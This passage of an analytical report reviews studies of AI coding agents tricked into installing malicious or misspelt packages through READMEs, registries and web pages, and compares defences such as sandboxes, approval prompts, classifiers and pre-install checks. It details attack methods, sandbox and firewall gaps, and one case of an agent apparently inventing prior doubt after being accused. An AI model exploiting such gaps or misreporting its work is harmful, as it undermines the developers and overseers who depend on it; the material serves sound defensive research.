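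The researchers also included a few harmless projects as controls. The agents did not flag these indiscriminately, but the sample was too small to measure how often agents reject safe packages.

The totals below add up all nine combinations. There are thirteen rows because one scenario had two versions.

| Flaw in the project | Caught before installation | Best and worst combination |
|---|---|---|
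| Obvious misspelling | 268 of 270 | 30 and 29 of 30 |
| Swapped letters in the project's package list | 270 of 270 | all 30 of 30 |
| Plausible alternative spelling | 217 of 270 | 30 and 2 of 30 |
| Misspelling with a plausible excuse | 234 of 270 | 30 and 13 of 30 |
| Project files that disagree about a name | 90 of 90 | all 10 of 10 |
| Hundreds of misspellings at once | 44 of 90 | 10 and 0 of 10 |
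| Private registry that also offers a fake popular package | 55 of 90 | 10 and 0 of 10 |
| Untrusted registry on the developer's own machine | 17 of 90 | 10 and 0 of 10 |
| Untrusted registry on the public web | 30 of 90 | 10 and 0 of 10 |
| Untrusted registry hidden in the package list | 25 of 90 | 10 and 0 of 10 |
| Known-vulnerable version | 0 of 270 | all 0 of 30 |
| Tampered installer settings | 30 of 90 | 10 and 0 of 10 |
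| Package name in an error message | 90 of 90 | all 10 of 10 |

### Names

Agents caught almost every obvious misspelling. Bagmar and Saraf think this is because models have memorised the names of popular packages and have read many security warnings about misspelt ones. Agents may therefore be strongest against a type of attack, typosquatting, that has worked well against people. The study had no human participants, though, so there is no direct comparison.

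Agents installed plausible alternative spellings more often. Most of these names differed from the real one only by a missing or added hyphen. Cursor installed them in 28 of 30 runs, while Opus caught all of them in both harnesses. A larger model wasn't always safer, since in Claude Code, Haiku caught 23 of 30 and the larger Sonnet caught only 19. Results also varied by package. Across all the combinations, agents installed one package's variant in 12 of 27 runs and another's in only 2.

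The hyphen variants are probably less dangerous than these numbers suggest, at least on PyPI. In a Python forum thread, *Pypi rename package to similar name without dash*, the owner of the nomad-tools package describes trying to register the same name without the hyphen. PyPI refused because the name was too similar to an existing project's, and only PyPI's administrators could grant an exception. The same rule would presumably prevent a stranger from registering most of the hyphen variants in the experiment. But PyPI has other lookalikes, including tdqm, a misspelling of the popular package tqdm.

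More misspelt names didn't make the agents more alert either. When one project contained 377 of them, three combinations caught the problem in every run and three never did.

All these names closely resembled those of well-known packages, so the model had something to compare them with. An attacker who publishes a web page doesn't need to imitate a known name. The bait packages in the PromptMink campaign had distinct names and matching documentation, so skill at spotting misspellings would not have helped an agent detect them. The study also doesn't cover names that models invent. In a side test where the documentation named no package, all the models worked out the right one from the project's code.

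### Sources

Agents missed untrusted sources much more often than wrong names. If documentation tells an agent to add an attacker's registry with pip's extra-registry option, pip can install the attacker's package in place of a genuine one with the same name, much as in dependency confusion. Most agents treated the option as ordinary configuration, probably because companies with private packages use it routinely.

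Opus in Claude Code was the only combination that caught every source attack in every run. When the extra registry was on the developer's own machine, Opus downloaded the package without installing it and read the code. It found that the package searched the machine's settings for passwords and keys and sent them elsewhere, so it refused to continue. In a run where Sonnet failed, it installed the same package without looking inside and reported that setup was complete.

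Bagmar and Saraf's results are less bleak than their statement that every other combination failed the source attacks almost entirely. All five combinations that used Claude Code or Copilot caught the private registry with the fake popular package in every run. Both Copilot combinations also refused the registry on the public web every time. Some agents succeeded because they split the installation into separate commands to prevent version conflicts, not because they were suspicious.

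Of these scenarios, the registry on the public web is the most relevant to attacks through web pages, since a stranger can't normally run a registry on the developer's own machine. Six of the nine combinations installed the package from the public-web registry in every run.

The weakness also exists outside Python. Bagmar and Saraf repeated the untrusted-registry test on npm and on Cargo, Rust's package manager, with Opus and Sonnet in Claude Code and GPT-5.5 in Codex. Opus refused before installation only when the registry was on the public web. Sonnet and GPT-5.5 installed the package without a warning.

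Tampered installer settings can redirect pip to another registry without changing the install command. Opus and Sonnet caught this in every Claude Code run, while Haiku missed it every time. Haiku often quoted the suspicious registry address but misidentified it as part of the company's internal network.

### Versions

No agent refused to install a version with a known vulnerability in any of the 270 runs, although the models could describe the vulnerabilities when asked. Opus named the vulnerability after installing the package in 28 of 30 runs in Claude Code and 15 of 30 in Copilot. The other seven combinations of model and tool never mentioned it.

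This failure is less serious than installing a malicious package. A vulnerable version usually does no harm until somebody exploits the flaw, so a warning right after installation still gives the developer time to upgrade. The project's package list also specified that exact version. An agent that installs it and then reports the problem has arguably served the user well, although this counts as a miss in the study.

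Whether an agent warns the user can depend on the package manager. In another experiment, Bagmar and Saraf told Opus and GPT-5.5 to install 20 vulnerable package versions with each of pip, Cargo and npm. pip and Cargo print no security notices during installation, and neither model flagged any of those packages. npm prints a notice after installation, which Opus passed on to the user in all 20 runs and GPT-5.5 in only one.

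Agents also choose vulnerable versions in real projects. *Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making* (2026) examined 117,062 changes to projects' dependencies. Agents chose a known-vulnerable version 2.5% of the time, and people 1.6%. The agents' vulnerable choices were also harder to repair, because 36.8% needed an upgrade to a new major version, which can break existing code, compared with 12.9% of the human ones. The agents' changes fixed 826 vulnerabilities in total and introduced 924. Agents and people may have worked on different kinds of projects, so the gap doesn't prove that agents are less careful at the same task.

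Agents can also choose old versions even when they haven't read misleading documentation. Sharma, Reyes and Monperrus (*YUL*, 2026) gave two agents 60 programming tasks that didn't mention any package. Claude Opus 5.5, running in Claude Code, chose an outdated version in 29% of the runs where it used the expected package. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, running in the OpenCode harness, did so in 39%.

The results differed between package systems. Neither agent chose an outdated Python or JavaScript package, mainly because they used package manager commands that look up the newest release. GitHub Actions, which are reusable steps for building and testing software, have no such command, and both agents wrote versions from memory. Those versions were outdated in all 30 of each agent's runs. For the Java package system Maven, Opus checked the registry in 24 of 30 runs and DeepSeek in 14. Agents seem to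 check versions most reliably when the usual command does so automatically.

An outdated version isn't always vulnerable, and the newest isn't always safe, as the malicious litellm release showed.

### Error messages

The agents rejected the package name in the error message because neither the README nor the package list mentioned it, and because the project already contained the component the package was supposed to supply. The first clue was absent from Hall and Engelbrecht's demonstration, where the setup notes also named the package.

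### What ten runs can establish

Many of the results for individual combinations rest on only ten runs. GPT-5.3-codex, for example, caught the registry hidden in the package list in 6 of 10. Its true rate could be well above or below 60%. The Wilson interval is a standard way to calculate the plausible range from the observed share p and the number of runs n, with z = 1.96 for 95% confidence:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

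With p = 0.6 and n = 10, the midpoint of the interval is 0.792 ÷ 1.384, or 0.57, and the margin on each side is 0.359 ÷ 1.384, or 0.26, so the interval runs from 0.31 to 0.83. An agent that misses anywhere from a fifth to two thirds of such attacks could produce this result. A score of 10 out of 10 would still be compatible with a true rate as low as 72%.

In the study's main experiment, for example, Opus in Copilot caught the registry on the developer's own machine in 1 of 10 runs. In another 30 runs of the same test, it did so in 9. The two results are statistically compatible, but a reader would judge the agent differently at 10% than at 30%.

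The interval covers only chance variation between runs. All ten runs used the same package, so the interval doesn't account for how the agent would treat a different one, and the spelling tests show that the choice of package can make a large difference.

### The same model in two harnesses

The 30 extra runs were part of an experiment on the harness. Bagmar and Saraf tested Opus on the same project, with the same attack, in Claude Code and in Copilot. Opus caught the untrusted registry in 10 of 10 runs in Claude Code and 9 of 30 in Copilot. The 95% intervals, 72% to 100% and 17% to 48%, don't overlap. Chance alone would produce a difference this large about once in 9,000 such experiments.

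This doesn't make Claude Code the safer harness. With other flaws, the advantage could go either way:

| Model and flaw | Caught in Claude Code | Caught in Copilot |
|---|---|---|
| Opus, registry on the developer's own machine | 10 of 10 | 9 of 30 |
| Sonnet, registry on the public web | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Sonnet, tampered installer settings | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Sonnet, alternative spellings and misspellings with an excuse | 37 of 60 | 55 of 60 |

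Bagmar and Saraf attribute this to the different safeguards in each harness. Claude Code pauses before it runs a command, which gives the model a chance to stop if something looks suspicious. Copilot tends to run the command and report afterwards, but its built-in instructions to the model emphasise security and led it to treat an unfamiliar web address as suspicious. The spelling results differed because Claude Code usually ran the README's install command as written, while Copilot first rewrote the project's package list, and the model tended to correct the name as it did so.

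The model also matters. Within Claude Code, Opus caught the local registry every time and Haiku never did. A safety score for a model or harness alone would therefore be misleading. Someone choosing a coding agent needs results for the exact combination of model and harness they intend to use, and for the kind of attack that worries them.

The explanation based on pauses and instructions is plausible but untested. Switching harnesses changes the built-in instructions, tools and approval settings together, so the experiment can't show which made the difference. Copilot also ran in a mode that skips confirmations. *HarnessSecurity-Bench* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of setting across several harnesses using the same model. Turning on automatic approval raised the attack success rate from 29.2% to 95.6%.

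The headline comparison also used a debatable scenario, in which the registry runs on the developer's own machine. Developers sometimes do this for legitimate reasons, so Bagmar and Saraf left the scenario out of their prompt experiments. Opus was still right to refuse, because the package was malicious, but trusting a local registry is less careless than trusting a stranger's website.

Other researchers have also found that the harness matters. *Beyond the Payload* (2026) tested agents on code projects with poisoned files. When asked to run a project's tests, GPT-5.4 had an attack success rate of 51.3% in Codex and 11.8% in OpenCode. When asked to set up the project, the rates were 31.0% and 17.1%. The setup gap could be due to chance, since the percentages suggest only about 40 runs each, but the gap for running tests is too large for that. The user's wording also affected the results.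 In Codex, the setup rate fell from 31.0% to 17.5% when the request was short and vague.

A harness can affect whether a model accepts a correct warning. Sharma and colleagues added a program that rejected outdated versions and named the current ones. DeepSeek treated these messages as possible prompt injections in 9 of 30 GitHub Actions runs, because the recommended versions were newer than its training data. OpenCode had presented the messages as ordinary tool errors, without indicating their source. Opus accepted the same corrections in Claude Code, which instructs the model to treat such feedback as coming from the user. The two models may also differ in how readily they accept corrections, so the harness may not be the whole explanation.

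### What security instructions improve

Bagmar and Saraf tried the simplest remedy, telling the agent to be careful, using three instructions of increasing detail with the three OpenAI models in Codex. Each percentage below comes from 15 runs.

| Instruction added to the request | Caught the hidden registry | Caught the vulnerable version |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% |
| Be careful about security | 33% | 0% |
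| Check package names and sources | 87% | 0% |
| Check for specific signs of an untrusted registry | 93% | 0% |

The detailed instructions clearly helped the models catch the hidden registry, but the general instruction to be careful may not have helped at all. With it, the three models caught the registry about as often as they had in the main experiment, where they had no security instruction and caught it in 9 of 30 runs.

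None of the three instructions mentioned versions, and none improved the result for the vulnerable version. One agent remarked that the version was quite old and installed it anyway. When the researchers told Sonnet to check versions against known vulnerabilities, it refused the installation in all 10 runs, compared with 2 of 10 without the instruction. Models seem to make only the checks that the user lists. A user who relies on instructions therefore has to foresee the type of attack, and the most detailed instruction in the table came close to describing it.

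Asking for a security review after installation also exposed the malicious package, but too late to stop its code from running. Sonnet installed the package from the local registry in all ten runs of this test. When the user then casually asked for a quick security review, it found the problem every time and recommended removing the package.

Bagmar and Saraf also reproduce a conversation in which a user asked Claude Opus 4.8 to install tdqm, a misspelling of tqdm, and Opus installed it. When the user pointed out that it had not verified the package, Opus agreed and listed checks it should have made, such as looking up the package's details and asking whether the user had meant tqdm. The package was harmless.

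The researchers call this analysis unprompted, but the user had practically asked for it. Opus also claimed it had been uncertain before the installation. It may have produced that claim to fit the accusation, and one conversation isn't enough to tell. The exchange does show that the model could describe the right checks when asked, which is consistent with the results of the later reviews. The researchers conclude that the harness should do the checks itself, and they built an automatic check that runs before installation.

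### Project files and web pages

In all of Bagmar and Saraf's scenarios, the flawed material was in the project folder, and the user had told the agent to read the project's files. None of it came from a search result, which is the main gap in the evidence for attacks through web search.

Some of the flaws couldn't come directly from a web page, because someone who only publishes pages can't edit a project's package list or installer settings. But they can publish a page that gives a lookalike package name, recommends an old version or tells the reader to add an external registry.

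Agents might be more careful with such a page than with a README. They rejected the package name in the error message because nothing else in the project supported it, and the same is often true of a package found on the web. But a vendor's manual can look as official as a README. In Pandex's laboratory tests, agents found vendors' documentation on their own and installed unregistered packages named in it.

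Shmueli's experiment with poisoned guides is somewhat closer to a web search because the agents fetched the guides with a tool, though they were told to follow them. He also varied the effort setting, which controls how much a model reasons before it acts. Sonnet wrote the fake package into the project in 13 of 20 runs at the lowest setting and 7 of 20 at the highest. Opus warned about the package in the Plaid guide in 5 of 10 runs at the lowest setting and all 10 at the highest. More reasoning therefore seems to help some models, but Haiku adopted the package every time, whatever the setting.

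It is also unclear whether agents respond to good evidence that a package is genuine. *Do AI Coding Assistants Check Before They Install?* (2026) points out that earlier studies, including Bagmar and Saraf's, did not measure how agents respond to the trust signals that software projects publish to protect users. An agent that notices every warning sign in these tests might still ignore a signed record of where a package came from.

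A direct test of the search route would put the same wrong package name or registry in the project's README for half the runs and on a web page that the agent has to search for in the other half. The project, model and harness would stay the same. Comparing the results would show whether agents act on a stranger's web page as readily as on the project's own files.

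## Limiting what the agent may read and do

Agents often fail to catch a bad package, so users and companies also set limits on them. These can cover which pages an agent reads, which commands it runs and what those commands can reach. The default settings given here date from October and November 2026 for Claude Code, from May and June for Codex, and from April for Copilot cloud agent, which runs on GitHub's servers. Some may have changed since.

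### Allow-lists of websites

With an allow-list, the harness lets an agent use only the listed websites. Developers who build agents with OpenAI's Agents API can restrict search to up to 100 domains, but the API applies no filter by default. Claude Code has permission rules that allow or block page fetches by domain.

Restricting the agent to permitted sites stops the cheapest attack, in which a stranger registers a domain and fills it with helpful-looking pages. It would have blocked the fraudulent websites in the Earn-then-Exploit experiments and the blog tutorials that promoted SolanaApis, unless the tutorials were on a permitted blogging site.

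Restricting the agent to a list of approved sites also stops it from reading honest blogs, small forums and the manuals of little-known projects, which may be the only places that explain a rare error. Someone has to update the list as projects change, and a developer in a hurry may add a site without checking it closely.

The fake OpenClaw installers would have passed most allow-lists, because they were on GitHub. Few programmers could leave GitHub off the list, since so much open-source code and documentation is there. A filter that checks only the domain can't distinguish a genuine repository from a fake one.

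A more detailed allowlist would help somewhat. GitHub says the firewall for Copilot cloud agent, which controls connections made by the agent's commands, accepts entries for a single path on a site. An entry for the genuine project's address would not cover a copy under another account. But somebody has to know the genuine address first, and the victim in the Huntress case was still searching for the program. The attackers had also given their GitHub organisation a matching name, so a person writing the entry could have chosen the wrong address.

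The faulty install commands that Pandex found would get through even more easily, because they appear on vendors' own websites and send the agent to a public registry, which must also be on the list for the agent to install anything. If the list also covers connections made by commands, it would catch some references to expired domains, but it might miss abandoned addresses at hosting companies. In Copilot's firewall, an entry for a domain covers all its subdomains, so permitting a hosting company's domain permits the addresses of all its customers.

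Anthropic explains that in Claude Code, the domains a user permits for sandboxed commands don't limit the fetch tool. But a rule that lets the fetch tool read a domain also lets sandboxed commands connect to it. A user who approves a site for reading may therefore have unknowingly given a malicious package somewhere to send data.

### Stored search results instead of live pages

An agent can also search a stored copy of the web. Codex has three search modes: stored results (the default), live results and no search. OpenAI's *Config basics* explains that the default changes to live results if the user gives Codex full access to the machine. By default, then, Codex reads the least controlled pages when its commands have the fewest limits. The Agents API also uses live search unless the developer chooses otherwise. OpenAI requires its own staff to use stored results in Codex.

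*Indexed Web Search* (Vaughan, 2026) describes a fourth Codex mode, called indexed, meant to offer fresher pages than the stored results with less risk than live search. It also cites a May 2026 disclosure by the security company Cymulate that a crafted web page could make Codex on Windows run an attacker's code.

When the agent reads stored results, a page's owner can't change the page just before the agent reads it or show the agent something different from what OpenAI's crawler saw. The agent's request also never reaches the owner's server, so the owner can't collect a secret by using the page to get the agent to put that secret in a web address.

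Users give up fresh information. ChatGPT's offline search works in a similar way, and OpenAI says that it can't retrieve pages missing from the index and that coverage and freshness vary by site and language. A coding agent would probably have the most trouble with new products, whose documentation is recent and changes often.

A stored page can still be deceptive. Vaughan writes that OpenAI sanitises the stored pages, but *Config basics* doesn't mention this. SolanaApis had been registered for two months when ChatGPT recommended it, long enough for a crawler to find its pages. The fake OpenClaw repositories were online for eight days.

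A stored copy can also preserve a mistake. If a vendor corrects a faulty install command, the agent may keep reading the old version until the index is updated. The same delay applies when a site removes a malicious page, although any download hosted there will be gone.

### Approval before a command runs

An approval step holds a command until a person or another model has reviewed it. This can stop any attack that needs to run a command, such as one that installs a package, but its success depends on how carefully the reviewer checks the command and whether the command looks wrong.

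Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts, and an earlier figure from Anthropic was 93%. Most of the commands were probably safe, so these numbers don't prove that users are careless.

Anthropic also reports an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers. They worked on coding tasks in a prepared environment and didn't know which behaviour was under study. Partway through each session, one approval prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, which suggests that people stop reading the prompts. Claude Code's classifier, the second model that reviews actions in auto mode, blocked 89% of the same commands.

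The testers had no projects or passwords at stake, so developers at work may be more careful. Anthropic doesn't report how many harmless commands the classifier blocked in the same test, which matters because a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%. The company was also arguing for a change to its own product. Even so, the human result is too poor to justify relying on a tired developer as the main safeguard.

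Installing a malicious package would probably be harder to catch than the commands in this test, because it often looks like any other installation. According to Anthropic, the classifier has two default rules that help with untrusted registries. One blocks installs that bypass a company's internal registry and use a public one, if someone has told Claude Code about the internal registry. The other blocks changes that redirect a registry setting to an outside host that doesn't fit the task. Neither rule covers a malicious package on PyPI or npm itself.

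Apollo Research, an outside AI safety organisation, tested how well the classifier resists deliberate attacks by inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding work. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier in response, the share of attacks it missed fell from 12% to 7%.

Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to try 72 prompt injection scenarios, involving harms such as data theft and fraud, ten times each. None of the attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex with its automatic reviewer. Anthropic notes that OpenAI has since updated that reviewer. Even with no approval step, the Claude models resisted all but 0.09% of the attacks, so this test shows little about what the classifier adds.

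Codex sends approval requests to the user by default. According to OpenAI, an optional reviewer checks for data theft, attempts to find credentials, lasting damage to security settings, and destructive actions. It can let low-risk and medium-risk actions proceed. An ordinary command to install a package with a plausible name doesn't clearly fit any of these categories.

Approvals take time and attention, and many developers avoid them. Anthropic found that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started in the mode that skips permission checks. It also found that users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. People seem to review a few important decisions more carefully than many small ones.

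A company could therefore reserve human approval for the commands that matter most. In Claude Code, it could write an "ask" rule for package installations, which would then require a person's approval even in auto mode. This is more reliable than telling the agent in conversation not to install anything. The classifier follows such an instruction, but the instruction can be lost when Claude Code shortens a long conversation.

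Even an attentive developer needs more information than the command itself provides. The Softjourn engineer who avoided a malicious package had looked up its age and download count.

### Sandboxes and network limits

A sandbox limits the damage a harmful command can do. The operating system enforces the limits on the running program, so they still apply when a malicious page has led the model to run the command or when an innocent-looking package contains hostile code.

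Claude Code's sandbox is off by default, and on Windows it requires a Linux layer. When it is on, commands can write only to the project, a temporary folder and any folders the user adds. The list of permitted domains starts empty, so each new domain needs approval. But commands can read most files on the computer, including those that hold credentials.

Codex limits writing in a similar way. Its commands have no network access by default. If a user turns access on, they can reach the whole internet unless a separate filter is also on. Copilot cloud agent has a firewall that is on by default and allows a list of common sites.

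An agent may install a package that searches for cloud credentials and uploads them, as the malicious litellm release did. If network access is off or limited to a few sites, the code may still find the credentials but can't send them to the attacker's server. Claude Code can also hide credentials from sandboxed commands or replace them with placeholders. When it uses placeholders, a program outside the sandbox substitutes the real key only in requests to approved sites, so a malicious package that steals the placeholder gets nothing useful.

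However, the sandbox doesn't keep the package out, because an agent must connect to a public registry to install packages from it. Copilot's default list includes registries for twelve popular programming languages, and Codex's cloud version has a preset list of sites commonly used for dependencies. The agent can download a malicious package from one of those registries in the same way as a genuine one.

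The cloud version of Codex makes credentials available only during setup and removes them before the agent starts work, which helps protect them if a web page misleads the agent. But setup also installs the project's listed packages with the network on. If an earlier session added a malicious package to that list, the package's code could run with access to both the credentials and the network.

The protection also ends with the session. A malicious package that did nothing in the sandbox stays in the project and may later run on a colleague's laptop or a company's server. A fraudulent remote service is even harder to contain, because the finished program needs to connect to it. A developer who believes the service is genuine will probably allow the connection.

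Sandboxes have technical gaps as well:

- Claude Code's search and fetch tools work outside the sandbox, so it doesn't limit what the agent reads.
- If a command fails inside the sandbox, Claude Code may try it again outside, subject to the usual approval settings. A company can turn this off.
- If Claude Code can't start the sandbox, it runs commands without one by default.
- Copilot's firewall covers only programs that the agent starts from its command line. It doesn't cover setup steps or separate tool servers, and GitHub warns that sophisticated attacks may get past it.
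- Claude Code's network filter relies on the site name that a program supplies and doesn't inspect encrypted traffic. Anthropic warns that a program may be able to reach sites that are not on the list, and that permitting a broad domain such as github.com can give stolen data a way out.

The main drawback of sandboxing is upkeep. Anthropic calls it "safe but high-maintenance", since each new capability needs configuring and anything that requires the network weakens the isolation. Some common programs, such as Docker, don't work inside Claude Code's sandbox. Within OpenAI, Codex can reach expected sites freely but needs approval for unfamiliar ones. This reduces the upkeep, but a person or an automated system still has to judge each unfamiliar site.

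### A page can supply facts without giving permission

Even with all these controls, the agent can still treat advice on an approved page as a reason to act. A different approach lets the agent use web pages for information but not as authorization to act. A page may be a good source for the cause of an error or the name of a setting, but its owner has no right to decide what happens on the user's machine.

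Xu and colleagues apply this idea in action-authorization separation, a defence against their Earn-then-Exploit attack. They think models can wrongly treat a successful check as permission to act.

The rule applies to every action on a company's list of sensitive operations. For an action *a*, it is:

Allow(*a*) = Source(*a*) AND Necessity(*a*) AND Authorisation(*a*)

Each part is either true or false, and the agent may act only if all three are true:

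- **Source:** the action comes from the user or a system rule, or the user has explicitly endorsed it in the current conversation.
- **Necessity:** no safe alternative would achieve the user's goal without this action.
- **Authorisation:** the company's permission table allows whoever originated the action to carry out that type of operation. The table refuses any combination it doesn't list.

If any part is false, the agent must take a safe alternative or, if there isn't one, report that it can't continue.

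For example, a developer wants to export reports as PDF files, and the agent finds a page that recommends a package. The company counts package installation as a sensitive operation. The source condition fails at first, because the developer asked for PDF export and the request for this package came from the page. The agent therefore has to ask the developer, and the condition is met if the developer agrees.

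A new package is not necessary if the project already contains one that can write PDF files, and the agent should use that one instead. Otherwise, the answer depends on how strictly the company interprets "necessary". A capable model could write its own PDF code, so under a very strict reading hardly any package would be necessary.

Authorisation depends on what the permission table allows the action's originator to do, and the originator is still the website even after the developer has agreed. Taken literally, the rule would block a package that the developer had just approved, unless the company had given that website permission in advance. Xu and colleagues may intend the developer's agreement to make the developer the originator, but their definition doesn't include this.

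If the developer's approval is enough, the agent installs the package, and the rule doesn't require a check of who owns it. The page had no authority, but it supplied the package's name, which may be the false fact the attack depends on. The same gap exists for the vendors' manuals in the Pandex study. A developer who asks an agent to install a vendor's tools has authorised the installation, but the agent may take a wrong package name from the vendor's own documentation.

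The rule works better against the fake marketplace that told an agent to load a second package. The instruction came from the marketplace, the integration already worked without the package, and the company had not authorised the marketplace to change its systems. All three conditions fail, so the agent should refuse to load the package.

### How well the rule worked in tests

Xu and colleagues put the rule, the list of sensitive operations and the permission table into the agent's system prompt, the general instructions a model receives before the user's request. They tested this setup in the same 56 simulated companies they had used to test the attack, again with up to two attempts in each.

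They compared it with four existing ideas. Instruction hierarchy gives the system's and user's instructions priority over outside content. Verifiable credentials let an agent check an identifier or claim against a trusted register. CaMeL labels data by trust level and restricts which actions can use it. StruQ puts instructions and data in separate channels and trains the model to follow only those in the instruction channel.

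| Defence | Codex, attack success | Codex, tasks completed | ZCode, attack success | ZCode, tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.7% | 94.6% | 67.9% | 92.9% |
| Instruction hierarchy | 12.5% | 83.9% | 17.9% | 69.6% |
| Verifiable credentials | 17.9% | 92.9% | 12.5% | 91.1% |
| CaMeL | 0.0% | 83.9% | 14.3% | 94.6% |
| StruQ | 8.9% | 80.4% | 21.4% | 94.6% |
| Action-authorization separation | 0.0% | 100.0% | 0.0% | 100.0% |

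Every defence reduced the attack's success by more than two thirds, but only the new rule stopped it completely on both agents. The new rule also raised the completion rate to 100%, perhaps because it explicitly told the agent to look for a safe alternative. The experiment is good evidence that a clear instruction about authority helps against this kind of fraud, but much weaker evidence that the new rule is better than the other defences.

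The researchers imitated all four rival defenses with prompts. A prompt can't reproduce the special training that StruQ gives the model, or the software outside the model that enforces CaMeL's restrictions. The two agents also interpreted the same CaMeL prompt differently. Codex applied the labels strictly, blocking every attack but completing fewer tasks, while ZCode applied them more loosely and let some attacks through.

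The new rule is also only a prompt in this experiment, so another model might interpret it less strictly. A company that wanted a firm guarantee would need the harness to enforce the rule. Claude Code's classifier, which doesn't receive the web page's text, already applies a related rule that a user must name the specific action to lift a block.

Xu and colleagues also designed both the attack and the defence. In their tests, the agent could always finish its task without the harmful action that the website requested, so the correct answer to the necessity question was always no. The 100% completion rate therefore doesn't show how often the rule would block legitimate work.

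They report no attack adapted to the defence either. Their websites were built to deceive agents without the rule, but a real attacker might learn about the rule and change the website to get around it. Even against the original attack, testing 56 environments can't establish a success rate of exactly zero. By the Wilson method, no successes in 56 would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 6%, and that range accounts only for chance.

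### Why planning in advance doesn't cover a hostile site

The full version of CaMeL offers a stronger guarantee than a prompt. *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (Chow, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) explains that a language model turns the user's request into a program before it sees any outside content. An interpreter then runs the program. Outside text can supply values, such as a price or a date, but can't add a new step.

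Chow and colleagues applied this approach to websites with an agent called Baya. For each site, they built a documented set of operations by hand, such as searching for a product or adding it to a cart. Baya writes a program from those operations and runs it on the live site. If the program fails, the model receives only limited error information, so that hostile text can't reach it through an error message.

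In a security test called WASP, none of the prompt injections succeeded against Baya, while 16.2% and 25.5% succeeded against two ordinary agents that chose each step after reading the latest page. Baya also completed 77.8% of 581 web tasks, compared with 66.7% and 55.1% for those agents. It was slower, averaging about 327 seconds per task, while the others took 87 and 60.

These results apply to attackers who post on somebody else's website, such as reviewers, forum users and advertisers. Chow and colleagues assume that the website's operator is honest and that its software works as described, but in an Earn-then-Exploit attack the operator is the attacker. A site that the agent has just found through a search also has no trusted set of operations, because nobody has inspected the site and built one.

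The design also can't handle tasks whose steps come from the page. Chow and colleagues give the example of a user who tells an agent to find an email from their boss and do whatever it says. The same problem arises when a user asks an agent to follow an unfamiliar installation guide, because the agent can't write the whole program before reading the guide. An earlier analysis of WebArena, a set of tests for web agents, found no tasks of this kind. But WebArena's tasks include shopping and managing existing code projects, so the result is weak evidence of how often a coding agent needs instructions from a new website.

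False information is outside the design's scope too. Chow and colleagues mention a dishonest seller who gets an agent to buy a counterfeit while still carrying out the planned purchase. A malicious package can be installed the same way. A program written in advance might search for a PDF package and install the one named in the best result. If an attacker controls that result, the program runs as planned and installs the attacker's code.

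## Provenance checks and allow-lists for packages

A harness can also check the package itself before it runs an install command. A hostile page controls what the agent reads about a package, but it can't change the registry's dates, a public vulnerability database or a company's list of approved software. A program can compare the command with those records and apply the same tests however convincing the page was.

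### What each check compares

| Check | What it compares |
|---|---|
| Existence | The requested name with the names on the registry |
| Age | The date of the package's first release with today's date |
| Similarity | The requested name with a list of popular package names |
| Registry | The address the package would come from with a list of trusted registries |
| Known vulnerabilities | The package and version with published reports of flaws and malware |
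| Fixed version and hash | The downloaded file with a fingerprint that the project recorded earlier |
| Waiting period | The date of this particular release with today's date |
| Signed provenance | The downloaded file with a signed record of the source code and build that produced it |
| Approved list or private mirror | The requested package with those a company has already accepted |

A hash is a short fingerprint calculated from a file's contents, and changing one character of the file changes the hash. If a project lists the hashes of its packages, pip can reject any file that doesn't match. This catches a file changed after the developer recorded its hash. It doesn't help with a first installation, because an agent that has just found a malicious package would record that package's hash.

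An age check uses the date of a package's first release, while a waiting period uses the date of the release being installed. An age check can catch a newly registered name because its first release is always recent. The malicious litellm release would have passed an age check because it belonged to an established package, but a waiting period would have held it back.

### An automatic check before pip runs

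Bagmar and Saraf built a check of this kind for Claude Code in about 400 lines of Python and released it as open source. Claude Code passes each command to the check before running it. The check lets other commands through and asks seven questions about every pip installation:

1. Is the name one edit, two swapped letters or a hyphen away from a popular package's name?
2. Is the name missing from PyPI?
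3. Did the package first appear less than 30 days ago?
4. Does the command use a registry outside a short trusted list, or tell pip not to verify a registry's identity?
5. Do the package lists that pip will read contain other registry addresses or vulnerable versions?
6. Does the command switch pip to a different settings file?
7. Does the OSV database list a flaw in the requested version that another release fixes?

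A single "yes" blocks the command. The agent receives the reasons and can correct the command or ask the user, but the check never rewrites the command.

The researchers ran the check on eleven of their flawed projects, and it caught ten. It missed the package named in the error message, because that was a real PyPI package with nothing visibly wrong with it. Every agent had refused that package without the check. The check caught the vulnerable versions, which no agent had refused. Opus in Claude Code also caught ten of the eleven on its own, so the check and Opus together caught all eleven.

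The check would probably do worse elsewhere, since Bagmar and Saraf wrote both the check and the projects. They also acknowledge that it hasn't faced an attacker who knows about it. It reads only the text of the command, so it misses installations where the command doesn't name a package.

One of the ten successes is hard to reconcile with this design. In the project with tampered installer settings, the README told the agent to run a setup command that changed pip's settings and then started pip. According to the paper, the check allows any command that isn't itself a pip installation, so it would presumably miss this attack if the agent followed the README. The researchers say a production version should examine the final set of packages instead of the command, which would help here.

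The vulnerability test also has a gap. It skips any flaw that no release has fixed, to avoid pointless alarms. Taken literally, this rule would also make it skip a report that an entire package is malicious, because such a package has no fixed version. Registries usually remove these packages once somebody reports them, so the gap may not matter much in practice.

The researchers also checked for false alarms by running the name and source tests on the 1,000 most-downloaded packages on PyPI. The tests wrongly flagged five (0.5%), each with a name very close to another real package's, such as tomli and toml. That rate is low, but famous packages are the easiest to recognise. It also leaves out the age test, which would block every legitimate package in its first month, including ones an agent may need when it searches the web for help with a new product.

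The age test is probably the most useful of the seven against a malicious package that an agent finds on a web page, but it stops working after 30 days. After that, a PyPI package with a distinctive name and no vulnerability report passes all seven tests. The PromptMink campaign went on for seven months, though its packages were mostly on npm, which the check doesn't cover.

Tencent (2026) built a similar tool, Atuin, to check the dependencies that its coding agent, CodeBuddy Code, chooses on its own. Bagmar and Saraf would also like registries to offer a reputation service that agents could query before installing a package, much as web browsers check sites against Google Safe Browsing.

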